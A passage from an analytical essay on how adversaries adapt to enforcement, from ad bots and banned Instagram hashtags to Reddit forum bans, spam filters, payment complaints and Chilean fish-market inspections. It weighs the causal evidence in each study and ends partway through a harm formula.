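Some bots identify themselves as bots in the user agent, a line of text that names the software visiting a website. These should be the easiest bots to filter, but Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025, found that advertising companies had been showing them ads for years.

Adalytics sells a service that competes with the fraud-detection firms it criticised. It used records from three bots that visit web pages for harmless purposes, such as archiving and security research. The records covered more than two million websites over more than seven years. Every ad in them had been shown to a bot, so they worked as a large, unplanned seeded test.

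Thousands of brands had ads in the data, including the US Navy and the US government's health insurance site. At least one of the bots, run by the web-archiving project HTTP Archive, identifies itself as a bot and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013.

Adalytics also checked how a tool from Integral Ad Science, one of the detection firms, had labelled the visits. In this sample, the tool labelled 17% of visits by declared bots as valid human traffic, compared with 77% of visits by undeclared bots. Ease of detection made a large difference, but it can't explain why the tool missed some visits by bots that identified themselves.

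#### How the detection firms replied

Integral Ad Science replied that it had classified HTTP Archive's traffic as general invalid traffic. It said that its models confirm fraud only after a certain number of suspicious views, to avoid false positives, and that publishers decide whether to act on its warnings. It also argued that outsiders can't correctly interpret its internal decisions. It didn't give its own miss rate to compare with the 17%.

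DoubleVerify (2025), another detection firm, objected that over 90% of the examples in Adalytics's report came from URLScan, a security tool that does not declare itself by default. This is a good objection, because Adalytics had presented its work as the largest analysis of declared bot traffic, but it does not affect the 17% figure, which covers only declared bots.

DoubleVerify also reviewed the report's 115 examples. It found no sign of its measurement in 62, and 10 were too old to check. It had correctly identified the bots in the remaining 43, but only after the ads had appeared. This supports the firm's claim that it can detect bots, though the evidence comes from its own records. It does not contradict the finding that ads were being served to bots.

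The two sides disagree most about whether advertisers paid. DoubleVerify says it removes invalid views from the billable count afterwards, and Google's *Filtering invalid traffic to ensure quality* describes a similar system of credits. Adalytics wrote that log files and invoices "suggested" that advertisers had paid for ads shown to declared bots, but it warned readers not to draw conclusions about the size of the problem or who was at fault.

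DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*). The judge had to accept DoubleVerify's factual allegations as true at this stage, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the report was misleading. Adalytics argued in court that it had never said DoubleVerify's customers paid for specific ads shown to bots.

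#### Should companies block bots before showing the ad?

The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) defended filtering out invalid views after the ads have appeared. The Council's standards require companies to remove these views from their counts afterwards, and discourage careless blocking beforehand. The Council's reason is that blocking gives adversaries more feedback, which is also the reason DeKoven and colleagues gave for delayed removal on Instagram.

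The argument is much weaker for declared bots. HTTP Archive has no reason to evade detection, and its bot is on a list that anybody in the industry can use. The Council says that advertising platforms can block bots on the standard lists with "minimal risk". But it also says that detection firms often combine their judgements about easy and difficult traffic, so somebody could use a declared bot to probe the system. That is possible, but a platform could avoid this by applying the public list separately.

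The Council also has an interest in this dispute, because it accredits some of the services that Adalytics criticised. It acknowledged that it had not tested each of the report's examples.

### Ease or incentive?

Often one company detects bots and another decides whether to show an ad. The Media Rating Council says that DoubleVerify and HUMAN supply their findings to the platforms that buy and sell ad space, and that those platforms choose what to check and how to respond. A bot can therefore be easy to detect without anyone acting on it.

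For AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, the publication spoke to more than a dozen people in the industry, most of them anonymously. They agreed that the bots in the report were among the easiest to spot, and suggested several technical explanations:

- Selling platforms don't always pass on the user agent, so the buyer's software may not see the declaration.
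- Detection firms may check only a sample of traffic. One former employee of Integral Ad Science claimed that it ran bot detection on half. The Media Rating Council says that none of the services it audits use sampling.
- Platforms may let some bots through to train their detectors.
- Platforms may hesitate to block data centres because some real people connect through them, using privacy services called VPNs.

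A bot-detection specialist told AdExchanger that HTTP Archive's bots never share addresses with VPNs, and that neither training nor sampling could explain years of inconsistent results, which the specialist called "a detection failure". Others blamed incentives, and a former media buyer said the industry lacked the desire to understand the problem.

A simple model shows how incentives could matter. Suppose a platform earns a fee f for showing an ad to a visitor it knows to be a bot. With probability r, somebody later identifies the view as invalid, and the platform has to return the fee and spend h on handling the refund. Its expected profit from showing the ad is:

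(1 − r)f − rh

If r is 90%, showing the ad is profitable as long as handling a refund costs less than a ninth of the fee. If r is 50%, handling only has to cost less than the whole fee. Refunds alone therefore give a platform only a weak reason to block known bots. An advertiser can lose money even with a refund, because it doesn't cover data and other costs, one agency head told AdExchanger. The model isn't evidence that any platform reasons this way, and a platform that cares about its reputation might block bots even at a loss.

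Some publishers did filter the declared bots, which is the best evidence that incentives matter. Adalytics found that some consistently showed no ads to HTTP Archive's bot. The Arena Group, a publisher, told AdExchanger that it uses the standard list and a commercial detector, and withholds ads from roughly 40% of its traffic. Publishers have a direct reason to filter bots because they lose money when advertisers demand refunds.

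Incentives seem to determine whether a company filters bots at all, but ease of detection still affects which bots a motivated publisher catches. DoubleVerify checked one of the publishers that Adalytics had praised for blocking HTTP Archive's bot and found that the publisher was still showing ads to URLScan's bot, which does not identify itself as a bot.

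## Banned hashtags and banned forums: how communities respond to moderation

Unlike ad-fraud operators, who evade detectors to make money, people who post about eating disorders or trade racist jokes usually earn nothing from it and mostly want to find one another. This limits how well they can hide, because a post that no moderator could recognise would often mean nothing to other members either.

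### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In early 2012, journalists criticised Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr for hosting "pro-eating-disorder" content, which presents eating disorders as a way of life rather than an illness. By May, Instagram had begun blocking searches for some hashtags people used to label such posts. For other hashtags, it showed a warning and links to help.

*Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) explains why platforms chose to moderate hashtags. Software could not reliably tell an image that glorifies extreme thinness from an ordinary fitness photo, and human moderators had only seconds to decide. By contrast, users who tagged a post had already told the platform what it was about.

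People could still post with a tag Instagram had blocked, but anyone who searched for it could see the block, so users got quick and clear feedback.

Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, people largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to near-identical spellings. The researchers counted 672 variants of 17 restricted tags, about 40 for each. The variants got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than the original tags.

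The misspelled tags are good evidence that some users adapted. They are harder for other people to guess, so there is little reason to use one except to get around a restriction. The same reasoning applied to the stray punctuation in early spam. The evidence is weaker for the university's further claim, in its headline, that banning words "makes it worse".

The count of variants overstates the evasion, because some are plurals or words in other languages. People also misspell unrestricted tags, and the study had no comparison group, such as fitness tags that Instagram left alone, to show how many variants would have appeared anyway.

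Instagram was also growing quickly, and a post on a larger network may get more likes regardless of its tag. Comparing posts from the same months would control for this growth but not for selection.

Suppose casual members write half of the posts and get 20 likes on each, while committed members write the other half and get 30 on each. The average is 25. If only the committed members learn the new spellings, the average under the new tags is 30. That is 20% higher, even though no post gets more likes than before and total likes have fallen by 40%.

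Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, offers a different explanation. Before the ban, a search returned only the tag a user typed, but afterwards it returned dozens of similar tags, and so more posts. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, the researchers would have had to track the same accounts before and after the ban.

Posts with the variant tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. The ban may have made members more isolated, but the same difference would appear if the most unwell members were the least willing to leave.

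### Posts with no tags

A list of banned tags can in principle grow to include each new spelling, but it can't catch a post without a tag. Gerrard collected 2,612 posts from pro-eating-disorder accounts on Instagram and Tumblr, and only 779 (30%) had a hashtag.

She interprets this largely as a response to moderation. Some users clearly had moderators in mind, since they announced backup accounts or wrote in their profiles that they were "not pro-anything". But many people post without hashtags for no particular reason. Gerrard had no figure for ordinary accounts, or for the same community before 2012, so we can't tell how many of the missing tags were a reaction to the ban.

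The Instagram accounts weren't especially well hidden either. Gerrard found them by searching for well-known pro-eating-disorder terms in usernames and profiles, which Instagram did not restrict at the time.

The platforms also recommended this content, so users who received the recommendations did not need to search for a tag. When Gerrard followed the topic of bulimia on Tumblr, the platform sent her an automated message promising "all the best things about bulimia". Pinterest emailed her suggestions almost every day. Young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* said that watching one video on TikTok similarly led to a stream of others like it.

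More recently, TikTok banned #SkinnyTok after European regulators warned that the tag promoted extreme weight loss, but similar content persisted, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025). *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) explains that people also communicate through images and sound, which a text filter cannot read. Harmless-looking tags can also be misleading. *Blurring the Boundaries* found features that reinforce eating disorders in half of a sample of TikTok posts labelled as recovery content.

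The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* says that harmful content has "migrated" to TikTok from Instagram and Facebook. Enforcement on those platforms may have displaced it, but TikTok was attracting users of every kind, so enforcement need not have been the cause.

Restricting tags may still be useful. Gerrard suggests that the main purpose may be to protect newcomers. A curious teenager who searches for a well-known term may find nothing, while established members already follow the right accounts. If the aim is to protect newcomers, likes and comments from established members are the wrong measure. A better test would sample what new users see, much as Meta samples views to estimate prevalence, but neither study did this.

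### Algospeak

"Algospeak" is altered or substitute wording that people use to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". The misspelled tags on Instagram were an early example.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) finds that the more heavily a message is coded, the less likely it is to be detected, but also the less likely it is to be understood. The study tested this on language models, so the trade-off may differ for human readers.

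The trade-off resembles the switching condition, with lost readers in place of production costs. If a filter catches a message with probability d, and a share u of the intended readers would understand it, the share it can expect to reach is:

(1 − d)u

Suppose the filter catches plain wording 80% of the time and everyone understands it. The expected share of readers who receive and understand the message is then 20%. If the filter catches coded wording only 10% of the time and 60% of readers understand it, the expected share is 54%, so coding is worthwhile. But if the filter catches plain wording only 30% of the time, the expected share for plain wording is 70%, and a writer who uses code reaches fewer readers.

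A writer rarely knows d, however, and has to guess how strict the filter is.

In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) measured the results of such guesses in 200,913 videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels that summarise films. Most of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Zhao thinks their habits come mainly from Chinese platforms.

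Zhao looked for captions in which the creator had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters. About 80% of the channels had done this at least once, and 15% of the videos contained an example. These figures are lower bounds, because Zhao did not count other kinds of coding, such as emojis. Even words about killing, the group creators altered most often, appeared in their normal form about 94% of the time.

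It is unclear how many of the changes were necessary. Zhao restored the original wording in a sample of captions and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words. Between them, the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words creators had altered. They also flagged unaltered words thousands of times. A Douyin vice-president has dismissed some circulating lists of forbidden words as rumours.

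Creators did not seem to be more cautious when they had more money at stake. Zhao found that videos containing paid advertisements had an alteration rate about 1.3 percentage points lower than other videos, after accounting for caption length and audience size. Creators did alter superlatives such as "first" or "most" more often in these videos (3.0%) than in the same channels' other videos from the same day (2.2%). Chinese law prohibits absolute claims in advertising, so they may have been responding to a rule they knew applied. This evidence is tentative because only 498 videos contained paid advertisements.

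Zhao concludes that algospeak depends on what people believe platforms moderate, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Zhao also cites earlier interviews in which TikTok creators described moderation as inconsistent and biased. Many people who use coded words are not breaking the law. A sex educator, for example, may fear that a filter will flag a lesson as pornography.

These beliefs are hard to check. According to The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), platforms say they suppress only posts that break their published rules, but investigations by the BBC and others contradict this. Michigan Public (2026) describes researchers who looked for suspected censorship on TikTok and found no evidence of it in overall trends. They could not check users' reports that the app was blocking the word "Epstein" in private messages, because outsiders have no access to those messages.

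Coded wording is weak evidence of abuse, and it doesn't show that a platform enforces the rule the writer is trying to avoid. *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (2025) mapped 16 communities of drug-related hashtags on TikTok and concluded that they had formed around shared themes instead of evasion. Advocacy of recovery made up 34% of the content, and depictions of active drug use only 6.5%. The study covered public posts that TikTok's own systems surfaced, so it would have missed people who hid more successfully.

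A spam filter could safely treat bogus formatting code as a sign of spam, because legitimate senders had little reason to use it. A moderation filter that treated coded spelling the same way would wrongly flag sex educators and film reviewers who also use it.

### Reddit's banned forums

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, and the site can ban a whole forum. In 2015 it banned several for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, which was devoted to racism against Black people. Former members could still post elsewhere on the site.

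Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, followed 22,211 people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 who had posted in r/CoonTown. They matched each person with a user from other forums where members of these two also posted, choosing accounts with a similar age, number of posts and votes on their comments. The matched users served as a comparison group, which the Instagram study lacked.

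After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched users. The gap was smaller for r/CoonTown members (19% compared with 16%), but 21% of them had deleted their accounts, compared with 13% of the matched users.

Those who stayed posted about as often as would be expected without the ban, but used far fewer hate words. The researchers counted these using short lists of words that were distinctive of each forum and mostly used hatefully. Before the bans, members used these words more often than the matched users. Afterwards, that gap was 91% smaller for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% smaller for r/CoonTown. With broader lists that nobody had checked by hand, it was 82% and 59% smaller.

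The researchers also checked whether the abuse had moved to other parts of Reddit. Former r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their activity in 1,201 forums, and former r/CoonTown members had done so in 275. The researchers found no significant change in hate speech in those forums. Members created replacement forums, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks.

#### How much did members change?

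The headline figures include everything members wrote on Reddit, even their posts in the banned forums before the ban, so they can show a drop in hate words when members haven't changed how they write elsewhere. Suppose a member writes half of his words in a hateful forum, where 1% are hate words, and half elsewhere, where 0.1% are. His overall rate is 0.55%. If Reddit closes the forum and he writes only in the other places, exactly as he did before, his rate drops to 0.1%, a fall of 82%.

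That would still be a success for Reddit, since he could have taken the hate words with him. But it would show that he adjusts to his surroundings, which is different from giving up the habit.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko raise this objection in *Can hate speech be banned online?* (2026) and avoid the problem in their own study. In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for hateful content without suspending their members. The economists identified 112 of the larger forums and compared about 189,000 people who had commented there with other Reddit users, leaving out everything written in the banned forums.

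Former members used about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit after the ban. The result held when the economists compared people within the same discussions, so it did not come from members moving to politer forums. This is better evidence that people changed their behaviour, but the change is much smaller than the 2015 figures suggest. (The two studies used different forums and word lists, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.)

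Members did not leave Reddit in unusual numbers this time. Those most involved in the banned forums commented 5% or 10% more elsewhere, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Former members replied to one another more often for about a week, probably to discuss the ban. The increase then ended, which suggests that they did not rebuild their communities on the site.

Slur use fell about as much among people who had spent most of their time in the banned forums as among those who had commented there only occasionally. If losing the forums caused the drop, the heaviest users should probably have changed most. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that belonging to such a forum matters more than how active someone was there. But Reddit also prohibited hateful content sitewide on the same day, so members may have been reacting to the new rule, or volunteer moderators in other forums may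 have become stricter.

Measuring with word lists can also make evasion look like improvement. A researcher who tracked only the original tags on Instagram would have concluded that the ban had worked. Di Lizia and Shevchenko acknowledge that their list of slurs misses hateful statements that use different words. I think this is a smaller problem on Reddit, because closing a forum gives its members less reason to disguise their vocabulary than blocking particular words would.

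Most research on Reddit's bans has covered only one or two notorious forums, according to *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021). The 2020 study is much broader but still covers only one website.

### Communities that left Reddit

Neither study could measure what members did on other websites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues write that the 2015 ban may have worked for Reddit while moving the behaviour elsewhere.

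Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied this kind of displacement in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). They followed r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum associated with misogyny, as each moved to its own website. They measured users' activity and signs of hostility and radicalisation in their posts before and after each move.

Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But the language of r/The_Donald's users showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move. Harm could therefore have fallen because fewer people took part, or risen because those who did became more extreme. Counting posts isn't enough to determine which effect was larger.

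Both communities also had unusual help in moving. Members of r/The_Donald were already considering a move in 2017, and after Reddit restricted the forum in 2019, its moderators built a backup site and advertised it in pinned posts. After the r/Incels ban, its founder created a new site and former members organised the move through Discord, a chat service. The researchers deliberately chose communities whose leaders supported the move and whose new sites were public. Communities that scattered may have lost much more of their activity, and those that moved to private chats would be difficult to study.

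### Why a forum is harder to replace than a word

Users can respell a banned hashtag with almost no effort, and those who follow one another's accounts stay connected whichever tag they use. Members of a closed forum, however, have to find one another again.

Suppose each member independently finds the new forum with probability p. Two members can meet there only if both find it, so the share of pairs that stay in contact is p². If half the members arrive, a quarter of the pairs remain, compared with 81% if 90% arrive. So it matters whether leaders can advertise a new site before the old forum closes. In practice, friends will often move together, so the loss may be smaller than p² implies.

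A replacement forum also has to be easy for former members to find, so the platform's staff can easily find it too. Forums with names like r/fatpeoplehate2 did not last long. In terms of the switching condition, closing a forum makes the alternative harder to adopt, whereas blocking a tag leaves an alternative that takes almost no effort.

These comparisons involve different platforms and different kinds of people, so they can't prove that closing forums works better than blocking words. People with eating disorders may need their community more than people who enjoy mocking strangers do, and so may try harder to keep it.

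Instagram had no equivalent forum to close. Its pro-eating-disorder posts came from separate accounts, so to remove the meeting place it would have had to ban individual users, many of whom were probably ill. Gerrard notes that such posts often appear alongside others about recovery and that some people find support in these communities.

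## What the cases share and where they differ

The other cases, like the hashtag and forum bans, differ widely in how adversaries responded and in how strong the evidence is that enforcement caused the response.

| Case | Who responds | Feedback | Cost of switching | Speed of response | Evidence that enforcement caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Many separate spammers | Filter's rules are public | Low for wording, probably higher for sending computers | Months to years | Weak: no comparison group |
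| Instagram scrapers | Automated accounts | Immediate: requests stop | Apparently low | About a month | Strong for the warning's first effect, moderate for adaptation |
| Engagement services, blocking | Four services | Immediate: the action fails | Low for cutting follows, higher for new networks | At once for follows, three weeks or more for likes | Strong: close to random assignment |
| Engagement services, delayed removal | The same four services | A day late, and only if the service checks | The same | None during the trials | Strong that they did not react, weak on why |
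| Twitter spambots | Unknown | Suspended accounts | Not measured | Not measured | None for adaptation |
| 3ve ad fraud | One criminal network | Blocked addresses | Moderate: new addresses and infected computers | Months | Moderate: one operation followed over time |
| Instagram hashtags | Users | Immediate: searches show the block | Almost none | Not measured | Moderate: the new spellings have little other use |
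| Reddit forums | Members | Immediate: the forum disappears | High: members must find one another again | Replacement forums failed within weeks | Fairly strong: matched comparison users |

Only the two Instagram experiments assigned enforcement at random or nearly so, and their controlled trials lasted only weeks. The email archives cover twelve years but provide some of the weakest causal evidence. We therefore know much more about how adversaries react in the first month than about what they do over the following years.

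### Why some adversaries don't switch

Adversaries with quick, clear feedback generally reacted fastest. SpamAssassin is an exception. Spammers could read its rules, but many did not react for months, because knowing what a filter detects gives them a reason to change only if they would benefit from changing.

The switching condition in its simplest form assumes that one detector judges everything an adversary makes, and that the only cost of switching is a higher cost per item. Spam often fits neither assumption. Suppose a filter protects only a share m of recipients, and that changing method also requires a one-off cost F, such as new software, which the spammer spreads over n items. The condition becomes:

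m(d_e − d_h)v > (c_h − c_e) + F/n

In a hypothetical case, a filter detects 95% of items sent by one method and 20% of those sent by another. Each item that gets through earns the sender $1, and the two methods cost the same per item apart from a $500 software upgrade needed for the second. Before the cost of the upgrade, switching to the second method gains the sender 75 cents an item if the filter protects everyone, but less than 4 cents if it protects 5% of recipients. The upgrade costs 50 cents an item for someone who sends 1,000 items and 0.05 cents for someone who sends a million. The large sender therefore profits from upgrading in either case, but the small sender does so only if the filter protects everyone.

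Crude and careful spam can therefore coexist even if every spammer is well informed. A technique can also persist for years after one filter learns to detect it, if that filter protects too few people to matter to spammers.

Some enforcement reduced abuse without pushing an equal amount into other forms or places, probably because neither the original abuse nor the alternatives were worthwhile any longer. Hublaagram stopped selling likes when it could no longer deliver them past Instagram's blocks. Closing a forum on Reddit also made the alternatives less valuable, because a replacement had fewer readers. Many members had probably posted abuse because the forum was there, and would not have gone to much trouble to continue elsewhere.

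The comparison risks circular reasoning because hardly anyone measured how hard it was to switch in these cases, so a change may be judged hard only because few people made it. A better test would predict people's responses from what was known beforehand about how hard it was to switch.

### Two formal accounts

Dalvi and colleagues tested their game between spammer and filter on real messages. Their filter adds up evidence from the words in a message, with each word contributing more if it is commoner in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter anticipates that the spammer will make the cheapest changes that get a message through. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which original spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

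P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

A message that looks innocent becomes suspicious if it is exactly what a disguised spam message would look like.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a second filter, designed to anticipate the additions, missed 93. The second filter flagged no legitimate messages as spam, and the ordinary filter flagged two. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the second filter missed 164.

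These results are impressive, but the filter had the simulated spammer's exact costs and was designed for spammers who always act rationally. Its formula assigns zero probability to spam that the sender could profitably have disguised but didn't, so applying it literally would let the crudest messages through. That would be a serious mistake with real email, where many spammers seem to keep using old methods. An operator would also need to run an ordinary filter.

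Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds, and the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammer dropped them. The filter then began to treat the words as innocent again, and the cycle repeated. The model predicts that old tricks will return when filters stop penalising them. Pre-2002 spam did return slightly after SpamAssassin's developers stopped maintaining the relevant rules, which is weak evidence for this prediction.

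In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the defender moves first by publishing a rule, knowing that people will respond to it. The model covers honest people as well as abusers. For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if schools used it to choose students, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so anyone facing rejection will bear a cost of up to 2 to be accepted. Hardt and colleagues focus on "separable" costs. Roughly, this means that each state has a number, and the cost of moving to a state with a higher number is the difference between the two. The defender's best rule is then a threshold on that number, set higher to allow for gaming.

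Suppose a platform judges accounts by a feature that costs 1 per unit to increase. Genuine accounts have more than 5 units and abusive accounts have 5 or fewer. With a threshold just above 5, an abusive account with 4 units can buy enough units to be accepted. A threshold of 7 keeps out all the abusive accounts, because reaching it would cost them at least 2. But a genuine account with 5.5 units has to spend 1.5 to be accepted.

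In this example, honest users game the system after the abusers give up. Something similar may be happening when sex educators disguise ordinary words to avoid a filter. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier more robust to gaming also widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups. Making evasion harder can therefore do harm even if the classifier makes no more mistakes.

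Dalvi and colleagues' model predicts a cycle, while Hardt and colleagues' predicts a stable rule as long as the difficulty of changing each feature stays the same. The cycle seems to describe features that are easy to change, such as words, better than the stable rule does, while the stable rule suits features that are hard to fake. Under Hardt and colleagues' model, defenders should look for these hard-to-fake features even if another feature identified past abuse more accurately.

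#### When costs and classifiers are unknown

Both models assume that the adversary knows the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge unrealistic and study attackers who have to reverse-engineer the filter. Hardt and colleagues argue, however, that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. Boostgram learned this way, by probing Instagram's threshold. But many of the words that Chinese-language film channels disguised did not trigger the checking tools that creators use, so adversaries can also be badly wrong about what a platform detects. Neither model allows for this kind of ignorance, which platforms exploit when they delay removal.

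Defenders rarely know adversaries' costs either. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the separable-cost assumption strong and "somewhat unrealistic". Hardt and colleagues prove that without it, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) lets costs differ between people and has the defender learn from how they respond.

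A rough estimate of how hard it is to game a classifier may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had modelled this difficulty inaccurately and there was only a little gaming. Changes in the difficulty are a bigger problem. A threshold that assumes rewording takes a person ten minutes will fail once a language model can do it in seconds.

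### Cutting off the payments

A spammer who sells pills needs a message that gets past filters, a website and a way to take card payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed spam through all these stages. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases. In one example, hijacked computers sent an advert for Viagra. The website was hosted in Brazil, the payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from India.

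Sellers could choose among many domain names and servers, but few banks. A handful processed payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. This made banks an obvious target, though Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing them might not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the time and money that switching takes. A seller can replace a suspended domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks that accept high-risk sellers also commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days, which a seller may lose along with the account. Here, at least, we know that switching banks is expensive without having to infer it from how few sellers switched.

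The sellers also could absorb only limited extra costs. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, gives costs of 83.6% of revenue and a profit of 16.3% in slides on the spam business. If sales stayed the same, a cost increase of about a fifth would eliminate the profit.

In late 2011, brand owners stepped up a campaign against these accounts. They bought goods from the sites to identify the sellers' banks, then complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. McCoy and colleagues were already placing their own orders with 40 sales programs, and 429 of these orders succeeded. The table shows what they found after a seller's account fell out of use.

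| Next outcome | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Sellers who lost an account after a complaint were much more likely to change banks, but hardly more likely to disappear. The table includes only accounts that had already fallen out of use, so it can't show how many closed because of complaints. The timing is better evidence of that, since accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint, although the complaints were not assigned at random.

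The results also differed by product. After complaints, the researchers could not make another purchase in 6 of 16 cases involving counterfeit software, compared with 4 of 32 involving medicines. A major software company had pursued every program and each new account a program opened. A participant in an underground forum wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", meaning those that sold counterfeit software. But a Latvian bank that several of these programs used got into serious trouble at about the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause.

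Online pharmacies adapted more successfully. Some asked new customers for identity documents, partly to keep out undercover buyers. These checks also turned away genuine customers, and one of the pharmacies' marketers reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Many pharmacies also disguised their payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong category code rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Miscoding payments broke the card networks' rules, so a bank could close the account even if no brand owner complained.

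The pharmacies' evasions cost them customers or put their new accounts at greater risk, whereas respelling a hashtag costs almost nothing.

Targeting other scarce supplies can have a similar effect. Google (2015) reports that it raised the black-market price of its accounts by 30–40% by studying how criminals registered them in bulk. The price is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how many accounts Google detects, but Google does not say whether abuse fell as a result.

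### Inspections that vendors couldn't predict

An experiment in Chilean street markets tested the effect of inspections that vendors couldn't predict. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish breed. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups of vendors to receive inspections during the 2015 ban. The fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings. Researchers posing as shoppers then asked for hake, including at stalls where none was on display. Few of the online cases have both random assignment and a measure of abuse that doesn't depend on enforcement.

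Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden and "frozen" hake, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Some vendors kept the fish out of sight in coolers. Others put it on ice and claimed they had bought it before the ban, an excuse inspectors tended to accept.

By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid or froze it. The shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one, so the hiding and freezing are strong evidence of adaptation. Selection probably explains part of the 70% figure, because vendors who were only willing to sell openly may have stopped selling hake.

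Inspectors visited some groups on a regular schedule and others at unpredictable times. Unpredictable inspections reduced sales of all forms of hake by 19.2 points, compared with 6.0 points for predictable ones, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

Suppose a vendor can make $20 from hake on each of two market days a week, and an inspector visits on one of them. If the vendor knows which day, he can safely sell on the other. If he doesn't, selling on either day carries a 50% chance of a $200 fine. The expected fine of $100 is more than the $20 he would make, so he shouldn't sell on either day.

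Unpredictability works less well when inspections are rare. If the chance of a visit is 8% on each of the two days, the average fine is $16 and the vendor sells on both. Concentrating the same number of visits on one day raises the chance there to 16% and the average fine to $32, which at least stops sales on that day. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model also finds that an inspector with very little capacity does better in the long run by targeting one market.

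They also argue that inspecting too often can backfire by teaching vendors how to evade. Weekly inspections reduced sales by 16.2 points and twice-weekly inspections by 7.0, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.28).

In some areas, the government instead sent residents letters and put up posters asking them not to buy hake. Sales of all forms fell by about 13 points, although this estimate is also uncertain. The shoppers found no hidden or frozen fish where the campaign ran without inspections. The campaign cost $4.98 for each fish it saved, compared with $4.51 for unpredictable inspections and $13.11 for predictable ones. The government later expanded the campaign and made its inspections of important markets less predictable, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* by J-PAL, a research centre that helped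 run the study.

Persuading customers not to buy lowers v, the value of a sale, whether the vendor displays the fish or hides it. This weakens the incentive to adopt the hard form, which better detection of the easy form does not do. Cutting off a spammer's payments has the same advantage, because it makes every message less valuable however the spammer gets it past the filter.

### When enforcing against easy targets makes sense

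Acting on easily detected cases takes little effort, usually causes few false positives, removes a lot of abuse and makes abuse harder for adversaries. It is a sound policy as long as the operator doesn't neglect the form that is harder to detect, and that form is either difficult to adopt or not much more harmful than the easily detected one.

It will usually be better than doing nothing. Suppose that without enforcement everyone would use the easy form, and that a hard item does H times as much harm as an easy one. If a share s of adversaries switch and the rest carry on, the harm that remains, as a share of the original, is:

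(1 − s)(1 − d_e) + s(1 − d_h)H

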